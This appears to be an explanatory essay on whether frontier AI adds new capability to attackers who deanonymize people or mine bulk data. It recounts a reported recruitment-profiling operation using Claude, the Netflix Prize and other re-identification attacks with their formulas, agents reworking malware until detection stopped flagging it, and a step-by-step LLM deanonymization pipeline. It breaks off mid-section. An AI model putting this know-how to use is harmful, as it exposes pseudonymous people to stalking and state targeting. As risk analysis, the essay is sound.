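# Is the help that frontier AI gives attackers new, or a continuation of large-scale data processing?

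## What does it mean to ask whether AI's help to attackers is new?

Attackers who gather information in bulk have to choose targets from it. Criminals, stalkers, spies and secret police have for decades used search engines, databases and statistical software to do this, and some now also use AI models that read and write text. Researchers and security officials disagree about whether these models add something distinct or do the same work faster and for less money.

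Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such attempt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose the report's cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and does not present them as typical misuse. An operator working in Chinese wanted to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units there. The operator had messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, which separate software had extracted. The operator used Claude to turn the messages into orderly Chinese-language records, match identities across platforms, map who knew whom, and pick out people whose money trouble, separation from family or political disillusionment might make them easier to recruit. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude also drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Claude refused some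 requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic banned the accounts and judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

An intelligence service with enough Arabic-speaking analysts could have done all of this by hand, but the operator did it without them. Whether that makes the AI's help new depends on how we define "new" and a few other terms that people in this debate take for granted.

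### Models, data and guesses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The set of frontier models changes quickly, and attackers do not always need the most capable ones. Apart from one case of illicit copying, the misuse that Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its Fable or Mythos classes. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search and code.

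Structured data sits in fixed fields, as in a table of names, birth dates and postcodes, so a program can compare rows without interpreting the entries. Unstructured data, such as chat messages, photographs or recorded speech, has no fixed fields. The WhatsApp messages were unstructured, and much of Claude's help to the operator consisted of converting them into a form a database could hold.

Two figures describe how well an attacker picks people out of such material. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that the search finds. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT; deanonymization means finding out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account.) They took 338 users of the technology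 forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, summarised what each had posted, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an agent with web search. The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times. For nearly all the others, it gave no name.

- Precision: 226 right out of 251 guesses, or 90%.
- Recall: 226 found out of 338 people, or 67%.

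An attacker can usually raise precision, but lower recall, by guessing only when the evidence is strong. A swindler may not care that 25 of 251 letters go to the wrong people, but a police force that used the same list for arrests could arrest 25 people by mistake.

Both figures also depend on which accounts are tested. All 338 users had an identity for the agent to find. Suppose an attacker adds another 338 accounts whose owners left no trace elsewhere, and the agent misidentifies another 25 of them. Precision then falls to 226 out of 276, or 82%, while recall doesn't change. Lermen and colleagues concede that their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, as one would expect of people who had made their names public.

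### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI model than without it. The baseline is the set of tools and help that the measurer assumes the attacker to have already. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for it:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without the model

The person without the model still has a search engine, public documents and ordinary software. If an analyst can profile four people in a day with these tools, and twenty with the model as well, U is 5. If the analyst could profile nobody without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a "novel-capability flag", which calls for the closest scrutiny.

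The choice of baseline can determine whether the flag is on or off. An operator who reads no Arabic and has only a dictionary will get almost nothing out of 100 Arabic chat groups. If the same operator also has a free online translation service, the unaided score rises above zero and the ratio becomes finite, though perhaps still large. If the baseline also includes last year's chatbot, the ratio may shrink towards 1. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baselines include earlier AI models.

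The word "uplift" also has more than one meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show, and because researchers on human performance use it without reference to harm. Anthropic uses it to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic has to estimate this after the event, because nobody can rerun the Syrian operation without Claude to see how far it would have got.

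Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines it similarly, and defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Marginal risk therefore depends on more than uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do a task. A model that makes a task ten times easier adds little risk if hardly anyone wants to do the task or if some defence stops it anyway, while one that saves every common fraudster an hour a day may add a great deal. Existing tools can include other AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 framework led by Stanford researchers, compares open models with closed ones as well as with older technology.

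### Three senses of "new"

People who call an AI-assisted attack new may be making any of three claims:

1. The task is new to the world. Nobody could do it before, whatever their skill or money.
2. The task is new to the attacker. Experts or states could do it, and now other people can.
3. The task is new at scale. It was possible but too costly to do widely, and the cost has fallen.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) draw a similar distinction in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They separate "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases speed and scale, and add a third category for novel risks from autonomous systems. The third category fits "new to the world" only loosely, since an autonomous system may do work that a person used to do by hand.

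The same activity can be new in one of these senses and old in another. Searching intercepted messages for people in debt or despair is old to the world, and presumably to Chinese state security, but it was new for a lone contractor who knew no Arabic. In another of Anthropic's cases, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to build a search service over tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen records, which let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Looking up a name in a table is one of the oldest uses of computers. The change was that one person could build the service.

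The "novel-capability flag" can hide these distinctions. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a novice who asks for instructions to synthesise a virus. The novice's unaided score is zero, so the ratio of aided to unaided score is infinite, but the skill is new only to the novice, because trained virologists already have it. A time limit can produce the same result. Nobody can read a million messages in an afternoon, so an unaided person would score zero on a test that allows an afternoon, but not on one that allows ten years.

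Whether AI's help with deanonymization is new depends on what one counts as the task. Lermen and colleagues write that language models do not necessarily exceed human capability, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but that they reduce the cost. Their agent took minutes and $1 to $4 per profile to do work that could take a person hours. They also write that the models in many cases allow attacks that were impossible before because structured data was lacking. The two statements are compatible. Investigators could already identify a single forum user, but none could have worked through every user of a forum, and no older program could have read the posts. Definitions alone cannot settle whether a large enough fall in the cost of an existing task amounts to a new capability.

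### The two positions

On the continuity view, AI speeds up methods that attackers already had, so they reach more victims but the methods and remedies stay recognisable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no new tactics in the cyber operations it covered, and no evidence that the company's models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. The attackers had added AI to routines they already followed. Bengio and colleagues, surveying the wider evidence in February 2026, concluded that AI had so far mostly accelerated or scaled existing kinds of cyberattack. Stronger models have appeared since, but the observation has held up reasonably well. In September 2026 Anthropic still described the attacks it had seen as familiar, including phishing, the use of stolen credentials and the exploitation of unpatched equipment. People who hold this view can still consider the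 danger serious. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender, writing in The Hacker News in April 2026, argued that AI does not have to be innovative to be dangerous, because a $500 ransom is worth collecting when the attack costs $5 to run.

On the novelty view, frontier models remove a limit that older tools left in place. Databases could store and match almost any number of records, but a person still had to read free text and judge what it meant, and attackers never had enough readers. Lermen and colleagues argue that this shortage kept pseudonymous accounts safe. They call the protection practical obscurity, meaning that the information is not secret but takes effort to find and combine. A model can read posts, infer facts about their author, search for candidates and weigh the evidence, and it can do this for thousands of accounts. Anthropic makes a related point about its 2026 cases,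 in which attackers processed more stolen data than any individual could have managed by hand. Each act of reading is ordinary, but on this view the scale makes the capability new. Few people would call tapping one telephone and tapping every telephone in a country the same capability, even if both use the same technique.

Both sides accept that costs have fallen and that most of the individual steps in an attack are familiar. They disagree about whether human labour was one expense among others or what had prevented certain attacks entirely.

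### Why planners care

The answer affects which models need safeguards. A developer that kept its strictest controls for things nobody could do before would have had little reason to apply them in the Syrian case. OpenAI's rule is broader. Bengio and colleagues report that the company rates a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", so help with known methods counts. But a safeguard also has to recognise harmful requests, and these are hard to recognise when they involve data analysis. The attack that Lermen and colleagues built breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking, which harmless users also ask for routinely. Open-weight models lack even that check, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's oversight.

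The answer also affects which data need protection. If models only speed up older methods, the data at risk are those the older methods could exploit, chiefly tables of identifying details. If models can match people by the content of what they write or say, forum archives and interview transcripts need protection too. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of them and judged that it had named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, though they could not fully verify the matches. The standard formal protections are designed for structured databases. For example, k-anonymity makes each record in a table look like several others by making the values in some columns less specific, but a transcript has no such columns.

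A further question is whether existing defences suffice. In his article for The Hacker News, Zugec holds that existing technology effectively stops every AI attack his firm has seen. His firm sells such technology, which does not make him wrong, but his evidence concerns break-ins to computer systems, not the analysis of public data. The answer also depends on whether a defence blocks a method outright, however often a machine tries it, or only makes the method slow and laborious. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, when they had, rebuilt it until they no longer did. New detection rules had been useful partly because attackers had to spend time getting around each one, and here the agents did that work. A public archive of forum posts lacks even that defence. Its contributors are protected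 by the work it takes to read the archive, and a planner who has relied on that protection needs to know how much work it still takes.

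## What could attackers do with data before frontier models?

Attackers could do a great deal with data before they had language models to help. Researchers, companies and governments developed the methods below between the 1950s and the 2010s, and none required a program that could follow the meaning of a sentence. Many still work. If one of these methods could already carry out an attack, repeating it with an AI model does not make the attack new to the world.

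### Linking one table to another

Record linkage means deciding which entries in different data sets refer to the same person or thing. It relies on the idea that a few facts about someone can together identify them as well as a name would, even if no single fact could. The computer scientists Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) say in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that this idea is at least 60 years old. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers, each halving the number of people who fit, would single out one person from the world's population.

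Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, showed how little this took. She bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, on two diskettes for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Most US states collected hospital records, and many shared or sold copies that left out names but often kept the ZIP code, birth date and sex. Anyone with both files could match the rows on those three fields and find a named person's diagnosis. According to *How unique am I?*, a page from AboutMyInfo, a project Sweeney leads, she found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, this way.

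The method works because the fields allow far more combinations than there are people. Cambridge had 5 postcodes, so with 2 sexes and 100 years of birth dates there were 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that postcode, birth date and sex singled out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could not explain the gap. But he pointed out that the full 1990 count was not broken down by postcode, and that the smaller sample with postcodes grouped ages in five-year bands.

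Golle's own method is easy to follow. The census tables give people's ages but not their birthdays, so he assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in one postcode, the chance that none of the others shares a given person's birthday is

(364/365)^(n − 1)

For Americans under 50, the median group had about 200 people, which gives a 58% chance of being singled out. If a publisher gives only the year of birth, the share of people singled out falls from 63% to 0.2%.

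To put a name to a record with a unique combination, an attacker also needs a second list that includes that person. Sweeney's team later tried the whole procedure on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers had shared their DNA and health details. About 579 of the 1,130 volunteers the team reviewed had given all three fields, and Sweeney named 241 of these, or 42%, as the security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct.

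Location records single people out even more sharply. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with each person's position known to the hour and the nearest antenna. They found that four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. An attacker might get four points from geotagged posts or by watching someone make calls.

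Critics objected that 1.5 million people is a small population. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a data set of about 20 million. De Montjoye and two colleagues replied in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) that El Emam's method assumes every trail is either unique or an exact copy of one other person's. On their own data, his method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, when the true figure was about 70%. Their model estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a data set of 60 million, with a lower bound of 22%. The share also varies by place. In phone data from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated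 Mobility Research*.

### The Netflix Prize attack

Sweeney's method needed columns that appeared in both files with exactly matching values. A later attack worked with almost any facts the attacker had, even if some were wrong.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, removing the names but leaving the films, the ratings from one to five stars, and the dates. Netflix assured customers that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably could not find them reliably in the file, because it had published only a sample and altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this assurance was wrong.

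Their attacker knows a few films that a person has watched, roughly when, and how much the person liked them. A program compares these facts with every record in the file and gives each record a score. With the signs written so that a larger gap lowers the score, the formula is

score = sum over the known films of w × [e^(−star gap / 1.5) + e^(−gap in days / 30)]

where w = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

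The part in square brackets measures agreement and equals 2 when the stars and the date both match exactly. A difference of one star cuts the star term from 1 to 0.51, and a difference of 30 days cuts the date term from 1 to 0.37, so an imprecise memory lowers the score but does not rule a record out. A film missing from the record adds nothing. The weight w gives rare films more influence, because knowing that someone bought an obscure book of French horror stories narrows down who they are much more than knowing they bought a Harry Potter book.

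The record with the highest score may still belong to someone else, though. Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the person might not be in the file, and some record will always score highest. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore required the best match to score well above the second best. Their program divides the difference between the two highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If the result is below 1.5, it returns no match.

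Suppose an attacker has heard a colleague talk about three films. The numbers below are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | Colleague's own record | Another subscriber's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.087 | Exact match: 0.174 | Exact match: 0.174 |
| Drama | 5,000 | 0.117 | One star and 6 days out: 0.156 | Exact match: 0.235 |
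| Obscure documentary | 50 | 0.256 | Same stars, 3 days out: 0.487 | Never rated it: 0 |
| Total | | | 0.817 | 0.409 |

The other subscriber's record matches the attacker's information exactly on two of the three films, while the attacker has details wrong on two of the colleague's three. The colleague's record still scores twice as high, because only 50 people rated the documentary. If the standard deviation of all scores is 0.05, the top two scores are about 8 standard deviations apart, and the program reports a match. If a third subscriber had scored 0.75, the gap would have been 1.3 standard deviations, and the program would have reported no match.

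On the real file, eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two of the eight were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days singled out 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information, enough to pick one person out of about eight. Without dates, an attacker could single out 84% from eight films outside the 500 most popular, even if two of the eight were wrong. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again, with high probability it correctly reported that the person was absent.

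In those tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix file itself. To test the attack on real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films in public, often under their own names. Its terms of use restricted automated copying, so they tried only a few dozen users. Two of these matched Netflix records, at 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the second-best match. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2. Matches as strong as those two are very unlikely to be chance, though nobody could confirm them independently. The sample does not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. One of the private records showed strong opinions about political documentaries and religious films that the person had not rated in public.

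The attack made it hard to say which columns a publisher should remove, because any fact an attacker knows about a person can help identify them. Researchers later applied similar methods to credit card records, browsing histories and computer code. Lermen and colleagues then compared their AI attack with an adaptation of the original attack.

### Buying and searching

Most attackers could look up or buy what they wanted, so they did not need a scoring formula. By the early 2000s, data brokers such as ChoicePoint and LexisNexis were combining telephone listings, driving licences, car registrations, property records, voter lists and felony convictions into reports on individuals. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that a private investigator using such a service might easily have found two of the September 11 hijackers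 in the weeks before the attacks. One of them was listed under his own name in the San Diego telephone directory.

Companies also buy and sell links between their customer files. In their 2019 retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov say this market is booming and mostly involves no sophisticated deanonymization. A company typically replaces each email address or phone number with a code computed from it and describes the result as anonymous. The same address can produce the same code at another company, so anyone with both files can join them.

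Other services let people search material that was never meant to be public. Shodan, launched in 2009, is a search engine for devices connected to the internet, so users can find exposed webcams or industrial controllers without scanning the network themselves. Criminals also compiled stolen customer databases into searchable collections and sold access to them. One such site, WeLeakInfo, offered more than 12 billion records. For a few dollars, a stalker could search them using a victim's email address. US authorities seized the site's domain in January 2020.

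### A map made from public sources

Combining scattered records can expose equipment as well as people. By 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, had mapped the fibre-optic cables that carry US telephone and internet traffic, along with the businesses that depend on them. *The Revenge of Distance*, by Gorman, Schintler and colleagues, explains that no combined map existed, because private companies own the cables and mostly keep their locations secret. Blumenfeld (2003) wrote in *The Washington Post* that Gorman compiled the map from unclassified material on the internet. George Mason University (2003) reported that he and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, had also bought data from firms.

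Gorman and Schintler showed the map to technology chiefs from large financial companies. When they clicked on a single cable into a Manhattan office, the names of 25 telecommunications providers came up. According to Blumenfeld, the executives suggested that the pair should not leave the building with the laptop. Richard Clarke, who had recently led cyberterrorism policy at the White House, thought Gorman should collect his grade and then burn the dissertation. Michael Vatis, founder of the government's infrastructure protection centre, doubted that hiding weak points would work.

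A Homeland Security spokesman objected in CNN's *A Virginia Students Dissertation Exposes U.S. Infrastruction Weak Spots* (2003) that putting all the information together in one report created the danger. This is the mosaic effect, in which harmless items become sensitive in combination. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about compiled criminal records in 1989. Gorman eventually published his dissertation without the sensitive material. In 2006 he and two professors founded a mapping company, and Rappaport's *On the Map* lists the Department of Homeland Security among its main clients.

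Gorman was not an attacker, so his case shows that a determined outsider could assemble such a map, but not that terrorists did. Some of the available data were also poor. Gorman and colleagues warn that network companies' maps often overstated the capacity in operation and showed future routes as current ones. The alarm over Gorman's map also doesn't prove that it would have helped an attacker who had simpler ways of choosing a target. The research institute RAND devised a test for that question in 2004.

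### Looking for a few people among millions

Sweeney and Gorman knew what they were looking for, but governments also hoped to find people they could not yet name. After September 2001 the US Department of Defense set up Total Information Awareness, a research programme to detect terrorist plots in large collections of records. *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007) quotes the programme's former heads describing two kinds of search. A subject-based search starts with a known person and follows links to others, while a pattern-based search starts with a model of what a plot might look like and picks out whoever fits it. Congress withdrew the programme's funding in 2003 because of privacy concerns, but the *National Journal* reported in 2006 that some of the research had moved to a group linked to the National Security Agency.

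The programme's purpose was defensive, but a secret police force that searches a population for dissidents has to solve the same problem. Jonas and Harper thought subject-based searches worked. The September 11 hijackers had shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number, so an investigator who started with one hijacker could have found others. According to *Data Diver Disses Terror-Mining* (2006), Jonas had written software with CIA funding that found such links, and casinos used it. He and Harper objected to pattern-based searches because they believed terrorist attacks were too rare to supply reliable patterns, and that searching for people as rare as terrorists would produce mostly false alarms.

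Even an accurate test can flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose that 3,000 plotters live in a country of 300 million, and that a test flags 99% of plotters and 1% of everyone else. It would catch 2,970 plotters, but it would also flag 2,999,970 of the 299,997,000 innocent people.

Precision = 2,970 ÷ (2,970 + 2,999,970) = 0.1%

About one in a thousand people the test flags is a plotter, even though the test is far better than anything investigators were likely to have. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 innocent people.

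SecurityInfoWatch ran publicity for the paper under the title *Data Mining Doesn't Catch Terrorists*, which put false positives at over 90%. That number appears to come from the paper's discussion of direct marketing, where a company can tolerate most people ignoring its leaflets, and it was not measured in any search for terrorists.

Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, told the US Senate that the objection misunderstood how analysts would work. They would rank people for further checks, not accuse everyone whom a single test flagged. They would look for commoner activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft or illegal money transfers, and for links to known suspects. And they would apply several tests in turn. If a second and third test are as accurate as the one above, and their errors are independent, the figures change dramatically:

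| Tests passed | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,970 | 2,999,970 | 0.1% |
| Two | 2,940 | 30,000 | 8.9% |
| Three | 2,911 | 300 | 91% |

So the base rate alone does not rule out pattern-based searches. But this reply assumes that the tests are independent, which is hard to achieve. A student who travels often, sends money to relatives abroad and shares a flat with strangers may trip all three tests for the same innocent reason. In a 2008 report quoted by Smart Data Collective, the US National Research Council sided with the sceptics and judged that automated identification of terrorists was not a feasible objective.

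Many attackers avoid this problem because their targets are not rare. A fraudster who will rob anyone with a reused password has millions of suitable victims. A police state that does not mind arresting innocent people can also use a very inaccurate list.

### What still needed people

These methods all depended on structured data. The Netflix program used films, star ratings and dates. When an IMDb user had commented on a film without rating it, the program could use the fact that the user had seen the film, but not what the comment said. Researchers did have ways to use text. One earlier team had matched film titles mentioned in a discussion forum to users' rating histories, though users who mentioned films they had never rated could mislead the method. Others guessed who had written a text by counting features of the writing, such as word choice and punctuation. Their programs could not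 work out from a remark about a night shift and a sick parent where the writer might live or what she did for a living.

An attacker needed a skilled reader for that, and investigators reserved such work for valuable targets, as Lermen and colleagues note. Structured data also required experts, who had to notice that two files shared useful fields, write the program and tune it. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because these gave the best results in their experiments. Gorman's map took years, even with two colleagues helping him.

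The reader also had to know the language of informants' reports and private letters. Table-matching worked across borders because a birth date or an antenna number means the same in any country. Free machine translation was available online well before frontier models and gave an outsider the gist of a page, but it did not identify which page mattered. Jonas and Harper imagine a case in which an informant in Europe reports that a man visited Afghanistan, business records in Texas show that he took scuba lessons, and a captured computer in Pakistan contains a plan to use divers against cruise ships. Each fact is easy to state once found, but an analyst, or several who talked to one another, would have had to read all three sources and see why the scuba lessons were important.

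People then had to check the results. Narayanan and Shmatikov had no one to confirm their two IMDb matches, so they relied on the size of the gaps. Checking the three million people flagged in the example above would take about 1,500 working years at one hour each. An agency could fail to check even a short list if it assigned too few people. In late August 2001 the FBI knew the names of two of the future hijackers and had reason to think that at least one was in the United States. It assigned a single agent to search for him. The agent had never handled a counterterrorism lead and was given 30 days to open a case.

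## Which steps of the work do frontier models change?

With the older methods, people still had to read the text, choose the useful facts and check the results. An experiment by Lermen and colleagues gives some idea of how much of that work a model can take over. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, leaving out about a year in between. They tried to match each earlier half to the right later half in a pool of 10,000, of which 5,000 came from people outside the original 5,000. Someone trying to connect an abandoned account to its owner's new one would face a similar task.

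The table divides a job like this into eight steps and compares a model with the software that came before it.

| Step | Older software | A frontier model | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Copies pages or files that a person has chosen | Can look for sources and write the copying program | Speed |
| Extract facts | Fills columns that a person has chosen | Reads the posts and lists the facts that seem to matter | Method |
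| Index | Sorts records by field or by word | Leaves this to similar software | Very little |
| Search | Looks for the same values or words | Can also search by meaning, using embeddings | Method, though embeddings are older than frontier models |
| Link | Returns the record with the highest score | Reads a shortlist and picks one record, or none | Method |
| Judge the evidence | Applies fixed weights | Considers how the clues fit together | Method |
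| Set a confidence level | Measures the gap between the two best scores | Gives an estimate, or ranks the matches | Method |
| Write up or act | Fills in a template | Drafts reports, messages and translations | Speed, for anyone who could already write them |

Compared with what a skilled investigator can do, nearly every change in the last column would be a change in speed. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test in which models used simulated social media posts to link accounts and sort people into categories. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

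### Turning text into facts

A schema is a list of fields fixed in advance. For the Reddit job, the older method that Lermen and colleagues used as a comparison recorded only which communities each person had posted in. For a job involving professional profiles, they gave it 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages, cities, employers and schools. Neither schema has a field for a remark about a night shift and a sick parent, so the method does not record it.

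Some older software could pull names and places out of text or sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. But each program looked for one kind of fact, and its makers often needed thousands of hand-labelled examples.

In the Reddit experiment, simple rules first discarded empty comments, very short ones and bare links. A fast model then marked each remaining comment as relevant or generic, and a stronger one condensed the relevant comments into a list of details. A broad instruction to look for interests or incidental disclosures can replace hundreds of data columns. The model refused to summarise some users' comment histories because of their content, which removed 83 users from the test.

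A model can also produce the tables that older methods need. In an experiment with film forums, Lermen and colleagues had a model turn discussions into film titles, dates and ratings, the same kind of data as in the Netflix file. The model usually had to estimate the rating from the writer's tone. Once in a table, such an estimate looks the same as a rating the person actually gave.

Models can extract facts from images and turns of phrase in the same way. Anthropic asked models to work out where photographs had been taken, and one showed a pub called the Stags Head. Claude Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town, while the weaker Sonnet 5 chose Wellington after considering a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. In a test on old tweets, 17 people revealed where they lived only through clues like transit lines, local sports teams and slang, which few databases record. A single model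 can also do this in many languages, which is why the operator in the Syrian case could work without knowing Arabic.

### Embeddings and the index

After extracting the facts, the attacker has thousands of short descriptions and needs a quick way to find similar ones. Embeddings help because they represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the example here uses three per text, with invented values.

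| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A: "works nights on a hospital ward" | 0.8, 0.6, 0 |
| B: "nurse, mostly late shifts" | 0.6, 0.8, 0 |
| C: "sells used cars" | 0, 0.6, 0.8 |

To compare two texts, a program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. (It would normally also divide by the lengths of the two lists, but each of these has length 1.)

A and B: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 0.96

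A and C: (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.36

A keyword search would not connect A with B, because they have no words in common. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored embeddings closest to a given one. With a few thousand texts, a program can compare the given embedding with every stored one. For larger collections, engineers build an index that groups similar embeddings in advance, so each search checks only a few of them. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) note in *No More Free Lunch* that the time per search often grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, although building the index takes longer. If each step of a search halves what remains, a collection a thousand times larger needs only about ten more steps.

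All this is ordinary data processing. The neural network that produces the embeddings doesn't have to be a frontier model, and engineers were using embeddings for search years before today's models existed. The index stores and compares numbers, as databases have always done.

In the Reddit job, this search put the right person among the 15 closest candidates for about 80% of users. That narrows down 10,000 histories well, but no later step can recover a match that the search left out. Lermen and colleagues also found that a very high similarity did not reliably mean that two histories belonged to the same person. The histories of two night nurses in different cities may have more similar embeddings than two histories from one nurse who wrote about work in one year and gardening in another.

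### Weighing weak clues

The Netflix program could return only the record with the highest score. A model can read the whole shortlist and use details that the score leaves out. Lermen and colleagues illustrate this with made-up film reviews. One person gives a film 7 out of 10 and praises an actor in a rooftop fight. Candidate A gives the film 8 and likes the visuals, candidate B gives it 6 and praises the same actor and the rooftop scene, and candidate C gives it 3 and thinks the actor ruined it. A program that compares only the ratings would score A and B the same, since each is one point away, but the model picks B because of the text.

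Weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose that one of 10,000 accounts is the right one, and that each clue fits one wrong person in ten. Before any clues, the odds that a particular account is the right one are 1 to 9,999. Each clue that fits multiplies the odds by ten:

- Four clues: about 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.
- Six clues: about 100 to 1, or a 99% chance.

This works only if the clues are independent. If two of the six always occur together, they count as one, and the chance falls to 91%. A model can easily treat related clues as independent. In the film example, its explanation for choosing B cites "three specific details unlikely to co-occur by chance" (the actor, the rooftop scene and the neon lighting), although no one has calculated that probability. All three details come from the same scene, so anyone who enjoyed it might mention them together.

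The attacker also has to decide which matches to trust. The simplest way is to ask the model for a confidence score and discard matches below a threshold. For the Reddit job, Lermen and colleagues instead had a model compare the proposed matches two at a time and pick the more plausible one, then turned the wins and losses into chess-style ratings. Fifteen rounds took about 37,500 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of 5,000 matches would have taken about 12.5 million. This improved the results for Reddit but not for the film forums. The method also needs a large set of matches to rank, so it can't help a stalker who is trying to identify one person.

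### Working with more text than a model can read

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. This limit is called its context window. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the first Harry Potter book, which is about 100,000. A large leak can be far bigger than the window.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe one way round the limit:

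1. Software stores the text outside the model, and shows the model only its length and its opening lines.
2. The model writes code to look at samples and see how the text is arranged.
3. The code cuts the text into pieces and, where keywords are enough, discards the irrelevant ones.
4. The code sends the remaining pieces to other models, each with a narrow question.
5. The code stores and combines their answers, and the first model decides whether it needs to look further.

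With this method, GPT-5 answered 91% of a set of questions about collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, which were too large for it to read directly. The answers depended on only a few documents in each collection. An ordinary coding agent that had the same documents as files answered 94%.

In these systems, the model directs the work and conventional software does much of it. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) gives an example program that answers questions about monthly housing reports. A model works out the layout of the tables and reads the figures from each report. Ordinary code converts the units, keeps the newest figure for each month and calculates the answer. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) put long texts in a file and gave the agent a command line with tools such as grep, which finds lines containing a given pattern, and wc,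 which counts them, both from the 1970s. The agent typically needed 3 to 14 commands to answer a question. If the data are already in a database, an agent can write a query for the database to run.

The best way to divide the text among agents depends on the question. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) describes two common ways. For a count, each agent splits its share in half and passes the halves to two others, until the pieces are small enough to read. The agents then pass their totals back up. When order matters, as in following someone's movements, one agent reads the first part, notes the situation at that point and hands over to the next. Each agent also has to read slightly past the end of its piece to avoid cutting a message in half.

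Models do not always divide work sensibly without training. In Sandlund's tests, some models tried to read the whole document at once or handed the entire question to another agent. Claude Opus 4.6 created so many agents that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and it still counted too many items.

### How well models combine facts

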